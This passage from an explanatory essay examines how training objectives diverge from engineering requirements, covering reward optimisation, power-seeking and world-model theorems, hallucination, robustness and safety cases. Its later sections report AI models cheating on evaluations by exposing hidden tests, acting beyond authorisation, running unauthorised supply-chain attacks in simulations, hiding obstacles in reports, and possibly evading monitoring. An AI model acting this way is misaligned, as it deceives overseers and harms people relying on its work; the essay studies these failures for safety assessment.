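Turner raised this problem in a later essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. The essay defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimiser would rather have the reward than the pizza. Turner argues that we shouldn't expect training to produce such agents. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, use the reward to determine which actions to make more likely. The network's habits result from this process, but getting reward need not be its goal.

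Suppose room A gives the most reward and has a red door. A network that has learned to go through red doors will earn the maximum reward in training. If we then move the highest reward to room B without retraining the network, it will still go to room A. Its policy was optimal for the training reward, but someone who concluded that it pursues reward would wrongly predict that it will go to room B. Training can also fail to find the optimal policy. If shutdown gives more reward than room B, and the network's first few trips to the right all end in room B, it may learn to go left and never reach room A.

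Turner later added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which train a policy without building an explicit model of the environment for planning. Even for these methods, the claim isn't guaranteed to hold, because they can in principle train a network that does its own learning and planning. Mikulik and colleagues' bandit agents, for example, learned from the payouts they saw. Whether a trained agent pursues reward therefore depends on the agent, and researchers can investigate this by moving the reward and watching where the agent goes.

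*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) generalises the power theorem so that the agent need not be optimal, only retargetable. Roughly, an agent is retargetable if changing some set of parameters can redirect its choices from one outcome to another. An agent that always picked the lowest of the three rewards would also go right in four of the six arrangements, because the lowest reward is just as likely as the highest to be in one of the rooms. The paper proves that any decision procedure based only on the outcomes' expected utilities is retargetable.

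We could apply this to a trained network by treating the training rewards as the parameters. We would then need evidence that different rewards would have produced a network that makes different choices. The agent that never tried room A fails this condition for room A's reward, since raising that reward would not have changed its choices. The generalisation replaces an assumption about how good the agent is with a weaker one about how its choices depend on the training rewards, which we would still have to check.

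### From competence to a model of the environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent succeeds often enough at a wide range of goals, its policy must contain a world model, however the agent learned. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term to everything from video generators to learned simulators. In the proof, it means an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

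The agent receives a goal, sees the state of its environment and acts. A goal can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The theorem's main assumption is that, for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The agent is optimal for these goals if δ is 0, while a δ of 1 makes the assumption trivial.

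The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices between the two options in either-or goals. In a simplified example, a sticky door opens on 30% of a robot's pushes and swings shut again each time. The robot can meet its goal in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then push the door ten times, with the door opening at most k times, or it can press a blue button and then push the door ten times, with the door opening more than k times. The door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice and a 65% chance of opening at most three times, so an optimal robot presses blue when k is 2 and red when k is 3. Someone who saw only which button the robot pressed for each k could conclude that the door opens on about three pushes in ten.

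The estimate is less precise when the robot is less competent. When k is 2, pressing red is 62% as likely to succeed as pressing blue, so a robot with δ = 0.3 still has to press blue. With δ = 0.5, it can press either button when k is 2 or 3, so it may first press red when k is 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. With δ = 0.9, the estimate could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5.

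In general, if the true probability of a transition is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.3, this gives:

| Failure rate δ | Largest error, goals up to depth 101 | Largest error, goals up to depth 10,001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.065 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.009 |
| 0.9 | 0.205 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 | 0.648 | 0.065 |

The bound weakens slowly at first and then very quickly as δ approaches 1. Greater depth can make up for a lower success rate. An agent that reaches only 1% of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 10,001 has the same bound as a perfect agent at depth 101. The bound is weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in 1,000, it is about 0.0045 even for a perfect agent at depth 101, which is more than four times the probability itself. An agent can therefore satisfy the assumption while having very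 little information about unlikely hazards.

The result also doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't learn anything useful about the size of the probabilities from the policy of an optimal agent of this kind, because we can know that one action is more likely to succeed than another without knowing how likely either is.

They tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All of their agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became competent at deeper goals. In this small environment, low average failure was enough for the method to work, even though the proof requires a limit on the worst case.

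Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. This is true of the information in an agent's policy, but the theorem does not show how the agent chooses its actions. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem's assumption and therefore contain a world model, even though it does no planning. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not show what, if anything, an agent uses the model for.

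### Similar theorems

According to Richens and colleagues, the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that a certain kind of optimal controller always responds to the same state in the same way. A controller that did the same thing in every state would have this property. The theorem is famous for supposedly showing more than this, namely that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it.

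Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that can adapt to many changes in its environment must have learned which variables cause which. Succeeding at many goals in a fixed environment requires less causal knowledge. If two variables always change together, an agent can predict both without knowing which one causes the other, but if someone starts to control one of them directly, the agent will need to know.

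The proof by Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that randomise, though estimates computed from a randomised agent are worse. The paper also proves that even less general agents contain enough information to compute a model of the environment.

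### Testing the predictions

The argument from text probability assumes only that training pushes a model towards optimal performance, and it applies only where the model makes errors or some cases are harder for it than others. It predicts which cases will be harder, but not how much harder. Feder and Urbanke could predict how much worse their networks would do on shuffled labels because they knew the optimal predictor and had checked that the networks were close to it.

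Anyone with access to a language model can test whether improbable answers are harder for it. If they aren't, the tasks may have been too easy, the web text used to estimate the probabilities may have differed from the training data, or later training may have outweighed the effect. Researchers can check these explanations by using harder tasks, choosing a model with public training data, or comparing the same model before and after its later training. If the effect were still absent, the argument would be wrong about that model.

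The power theorem assumes that agents are exactly optimal. A single agent that shuts itself down can't refute it, because that agent may have one of the rewards that favour shutdown. Researchers could train 600 agents at the fork, 100 for each arrangement of the three rewards. Optimal agents would go right in 400 cases. If the trained agents went right equally often under every arrangement, the theorem would still be true, but the rewards would not be affecting those agents' choice. The theorem would then give no reason to expect them to avoid shutdown.

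The world-model theorem has an explicit tolerance, so a failed prediction is more informative. Suppose the robot's button presses imply that the door opens on 60% of pushes, but it actually opens on 30%. The robot must then have pressed blue when k was 5, choosing an option with a 5% chance of success over one with a 95% chance. Its δ is therefore at least 0.95, assuming the environment meets the theorem's conditions. Testers can get this number without looking inside the robot or knowing how it learned, but they need to know how often the door actually opens. For a system that works in a hospital or on the open Internet, many of the relevant probabilities are unknown, and some change.

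## The gap between a training objective and an engineering specification

A hospital or a car maker needs to know whether a network meets a specification, and a proof that it was near-optimal for its training objective would answer only part of that question. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car in front from a camera image, and an automatic braking system uses the estimate. Training lowers the average squared error on recorded drives. An engineer would specify much more:

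| Requirement | Example | How the average squared error treats it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating range | Speeds up to 130 km/h, day and night, in rain | Covers only the conditions in the recordings, weighted by how common they are |
| Tolerance | Within 5% of the true distance | Lets small errors in some images make up for large ones in others |
| Worst case | Never more than 2 m too long | Hides one terrible error among millions of good estimates |
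| Failure behaviour | Warn the driver if mud covers the camera | Ignores it, because a warning isn't one of the outputs |
| Safety margin | Report distances 10% too short | Counts the margin as an error |

The safety margin conflicts with the training objective, and the need to avoid the most dangerous errors can too. Suppose an image is equally likely to show a small car 20 m away or a large one 40 m away. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is 30 m, which is wrong in both cases and dangerous if the car is 20 m away, so the braking system needs an estimate of 20 m.

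### What a small average gap allows

Under log loss, the gap to the optimum is the average of a divergence that is never negative. If the average is 0.01 bits, the mean over contexts that make up 0.1% of the data can be as high as 0.01/0.001 = 10 bits, provided the forecasts are perfect everywhere else. Where the right answer is certain, a gap of 10 bits means that the network gave it a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A network with an average gap of 0.01 bits could therefore be almost sure of a wrong answer in one context out of every thousand.

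An average gap of g allows a mean gap of g/f on a fraction f of the data. To guarantee a mean gap of at most 0.1 bits on the rarest 0.1% of contexts, the average gap must be at most 0.0001 bits. Estimates for language models are far less precise than that. For the model with 70 billion weights discussed earlier, the refitted scaling law gives a gap of 0.10 nats, or 0.14 bits, per token. That allows a mean gap of about 140 bits on 0.1% of the tokens, so it gives no assurance about performance on them.

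These are upper limits, and most networks probably spread their errors more evenly. But an even spread can also be a problem. If a hazard has a 1% chance of occurring and the network forecasts 0.25%, the gap is only 0.009 bits. A network could underestimate every such hazard by a factor of four and still have an average gap below 0.01 bits.

Contexts that are rare in training can also be common in use. If the 0.1% of contexts with a gap of 10 bits become 10% of the contexts in use, the average gap rises from 0.01 bits to 1 bit without any change to the network.

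### Optimal detectors that miss the transition

A magnet loses its magnetism above a critical temperature. Physicists have trained networks to locate such changes, called phase transitions, from samples of a material's state at many temperatures. In *Replacing neural networks by optimal analytical predictors*, Arnold and Schäfer (2022) calculated what three popular methods would find if their networks were exactly optimal for the training loss.

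One of their test cases was the Ising model, a grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. In the usual units, the critical temperature is about 2.27. In one of the three methods, a network learns to tell samples at the lowest temperature from samples at the highest, and then classifies the samples in between. The estimated critical temperature is where the network's average output changes fastest.

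The optimal classifier gets this badly wrong. The cold samples come from a temperature of practically zero, so all the spins in each one point the same way. A single flipped spin in a 60 by 60 grid therefore proves that a sample didn't come from the cold set, and the optimal classifier labels it hot even though the other 3,599 spins agree. Its average output follows the probability that a grid is perfectly aligned, which by a rough calculation falls fastest at a temperature of about 1. A larger grid is more likely to contain a flipped spin, so the estimate moves towards zero and away from the right answer.

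Small networks, networks that stopped training early and networks with a strong penalty on large weights could all find the right temperature. A plausible reason is that they give similar outputs for similar grids, so flipping a single spin barely changes the output. When Arnold and Schäfer used larger networks or trained them for longer, the estimates moved towards the wrong temperature given by the optimal classifier. The networks that found the transition were underfitting. Arnold and Schäfer point out that the move towards the wrong temperature isn't ordinary overfitting, since with enough data the optimal predictor does equally well on training and test samples. They call this a "fundamental mismatch" between the loss and the goal.

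Worse networks don't always make better detectors. For three quantum systems, all three methods located the transition correctly with optimal predictors. In the Ising gauge theory, limiting the networks made two of the methods less accurate. One of the methods also worked on the Ising model with optimal predictors. It trains a separate network for every way of splitting the temperatures into a low and a high group, and looks for the split that is easiest to learn.

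A physicist who didn't know the critical temperature could still catch the mistake by repeating the calculation on grids of several sizes, since an estimate that keeps falling as the grid grows is suspect. The mistake can't be detected from the loss, because the loss is already as low as possible.

### Why good predictors of text make false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a language model that predicts text well must sometimes generate false statements, known as hallucinations, even if its training text contains no errors.

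Suppose the training text consists of 1,000 true sentences drawn at random, each giving somebody's birthday, and 200 of these birthdays appear only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next sentence gives the birthday of someone who hasn't appeared before is about 200/1,000, or 20%. A calibrated model, which training on a proper loss tends to produce, must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthdays of new people. Nothing in the text indicates which dates are right for them, so almost all of that 20% goes to false statements. If the model generates text by sampling from its forecasts, about one birthday in five will be wrong. A model that gave these birthdays no probability would never invent one, but its log loss would become infinite when a new person appeared.

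*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also offers an explanation for why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend changing how existing benchmarks are scored, which they think would be more useful than adding more tests for hallucination.

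The word "must" in the 2023 title is too strong for a finished product. The argument concerns a model that samples from its forecasts and cannot work out the facts in question. Developers can train a model to decline such questions or let it look up the answers. A model that often answered "I don't know" would predict ordinary text less well, because people seldom write down what they don't know, but a user may prefer it. The result is best read as a limit on models that are optimal for the training objective, and engineers can build a model that isn't optimal in that sense.

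The argument also leaves out the errors in real training text. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a test in which models repeat common human misconceptions. A penalty for guessing may not prevent these errors, because the model may be confident in them. The same paper notes that checking whether a model gives the same answer several times, a common way to detect unreliable answers, misses errors that the model makes consistently. The direct test of the claim that scoring makes hallucinations persist would be to train the same model under both scoring rules and compare its false statements.

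### Equally good models that differ in use

Even if the objective suits the purpose, it may not determine which network results from training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

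One of their illustrations is a standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person infects others at a rate of β per day and recovers at a rate of γ per day. Early on, the number of cases grows at a rate of β − γ, so data from the first weeks reveal the difference between the two rates but very little about either one. If β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1, cases grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, as they do if β is 0.6 and γ is 0.4. Both versions fit the early data, but the first implies that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies 6%.

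Networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The classifiers' accuracy was nearly the same on ordinary test images but varied much more on some kinds of distorted images. Networks that were equally good at grading eye disease also differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. Bauer and colleagues' ResNet20 result helps explain this, because combinations of weights that barely affect the fit to the training images can still affect how the network performs in use.

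The average score may be more informative than this suggests. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on several datasets and found that those with higher accuracy on familiar data usually did better on shifted data too, although the pattern was weaker for some shifts. The two findings are compatible because a large difference in average score is a reasonable guide to which of two networks will do better in use, but the average can't separate two networks with the same score. For an engineer, a network retrained with a new random seed is therefore a new component, and the old one's test results don't automatically apply to it.

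### Robustness as a separate objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. A network can be vulnerable to adversarial examples because it is optimal for unaltered inputs.

Suppose a classifier uses two measurements to distinguish two equally common kinds of object. For one kind, the first measurement averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. For the other kind, the averages are −1 and −0.3, with the same standard deviations. The second measurement is more reliable because its averages are three standard deviations from zero, so the best ordinary classifier gives it 30 times the weight of the first. But an adversary who can move each input by a distance of 0.5 can easily push the second measurement past zero.

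| Classifier | Weight on the second measurement, relative to the first | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best for unaltered inputs | 30 | 0.08% | 94% |
| Best under attack | 0.73 | 11% | 27% |

Each classifier is exactly optimal for one objective and poor for the other. The ordinary classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance. The robust one adds a constant τ to every variance before dividing, and τ grows with how far the adversary can move the input. In this example τ is about 0.68, much larger than the second measurement's variance of 0.01, so that measurement loses most of its influence.

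*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that the training objective determines which of these a transformer learns. The transformers have linear attention, as in Magen and Vardi's theorem, and learn a new task from unaltered labelled examples in the input. Adversarial training computes the loss on the worst allowed alteration of each input. If the transformer has enough layers and its weights minimise this loss, its error under attack approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve. The excess error is at most of order 1/√T + 1/N, where T is the number of training tasks and N is the number of examples in the input.

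Standard training leaves a fixed gap to the robust optimum, even with unlimited tasks and examples, unless the ordinary and robust optima coincide. They do, for instance, when all the measurements are independent and have the same variance. In a simulation with 100 measurements, a ten-layer transformer practically reached the robust optimum after adversarial training, while one of the same depth remained far from it after standard training.

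Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention to classify photographs:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Standard | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

The main theorem assumes that training finds the global minimum. Kumano proved convergence only for a two-layer version in which training adjusts a single matrix. The theorem also assumes that the tasks are rotated copies of one another and that the adversary can only move an input by a limited distance. It gives engineers no guarantee if users can attack in other ways. Researchers who tried to defend KataGo found that protection against known attacks often failed against new ones.

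### Scores gained by cheating

A model can sometimes raise its score without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it used exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

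METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three use data from the same evaluation. METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Its task suite, introduced in January (METR, 2026), contains 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

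METR usually counts cheating as failure, which suits a customer who wants working software. This may underestimate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success measures a different skill, the ability to make the test report a success, which someone designing a scoring system would want to know about. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the network. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

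If the rewards in training come from similar automatic tests, undetected cheating earns the full reward. A model that cheats could then be closer to the optimum of its training objective than an honest one. METR's evaluation doesn't show that this is why GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

### A stronger model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

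Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was more capable on complex tasks and better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness" (stopping before a task is complete). But it could also continue without asking permission and use outside tools when that might be unsafe. These changes may be related. An agent that stops at every obstacle stays within its limits but finishes little, and training that rewards finished tasks more reliably than it penalises overstepping would favour an agent that keeps going. OpenAI had not established the cause when it shelved the model.

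The UK's AI Security Institute had already found a similar problem in the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets even though its instructions ruled out anything not listed. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have recognised that they were simulations, so we can't treat these percentages as failure rates for ordinary use. The tests are still good evidence that the model sometimes broke an explicit rule.

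OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model doesn't seem to have solved the reporting problem. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception". A developer can therefore release a model that falls short on one requirement if it judges the model acceptable overall, and users need to know where the model falls short.

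### Training on the requirement

The most direct remedy is to put the requirement into the training objective, as adversarial training does for small alterations. For the network that estimates distances, engineers could replace squared error with a loss that penalizes each metre of overestimation nine times as heavily as a metre of underestimation. The true distance would then exceed the best estimate about 90% of the time. For the car that is equally likely to be 20 m or 40 m away, the best estimate would be 20 m.

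The new loss is still an average, so it can be low despite rare failures. It also works only if the training software can detect violations of the requirement. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 10% of the time and earns one point, while cheating earns one point if it goes undetected and loses three if it doesn't. If the software detects 20% of cheating, cheating earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, twice as much as honesty. At a detection rate of 25%, the average falls to zero. But some ways of cheating are harder to detect, and training will favour those.

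METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Penalising bad intentions in that text could teach a model to hide them, and the developer would lose a useful way of noticing them.

### Testing the requirement separately

Developers can also keep some requirements out of training and check afterwards whether the model meets them. OpenAI says it had an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of GPT-6 Astra.

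Rare failures take a lot of testing to rule out. If a network passes n independent trials without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. It therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the network fails less than once in 1,000 cases, and about three million to show that it fails less than once in a million. If the requirement concerns contexts that make up 0.1% of the data, random sampling needs about three million cases to produce 3,000 relevant ones. Testers can avoid most of this work by creating those contexts themselves, if they know which ones to create. OpenAI, for example, retests its models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) found in earlier testing, which shows whether an old weakness has returned but can't reveal a new kind.

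Repeated testing also weakens the evidence. A network with a failure rate of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 trials without failing. A developer who tests up to five such versions and releases the first that passes has about a 90% chance of releasing one.

The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. According to thezvi, OpenAI found more signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra that the model could tell it was being tested. If knowing this affects the model's behaviour, even millions of successful trials may be weak evidence of what it does for a customer.

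### Safety cases

When neither training nor testing settles the matter, engineers can write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and rail. For the braking system, the main claim might be that it causes less than one serious collision per billion kilometres. Supporting claims could cover the accuracy of the distance estimates, how often the camera fails, and whether an independent radar would catch the camera's mistakes. A measured gap to the optimum could support the claim about accuracy only with evidence that the roads resemble the training data and that the errors aren't concentrated in dangerous situations.

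*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an advanced AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol concludes that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR couldn't measure the model's time horizon reliably, but other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that it wasn't far ahead of existing models. METR also found some reassurance in the model's visible faults, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably detect something worse.

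This second argument weakens if the faults disappear. METR says that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. It adds that testing before release can't rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems. A safety case that relies on monitoring therefore needs separate evidence that the monitoring works, such as a trial in which testers plant known faults and count how many are caught.

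People can also use a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.
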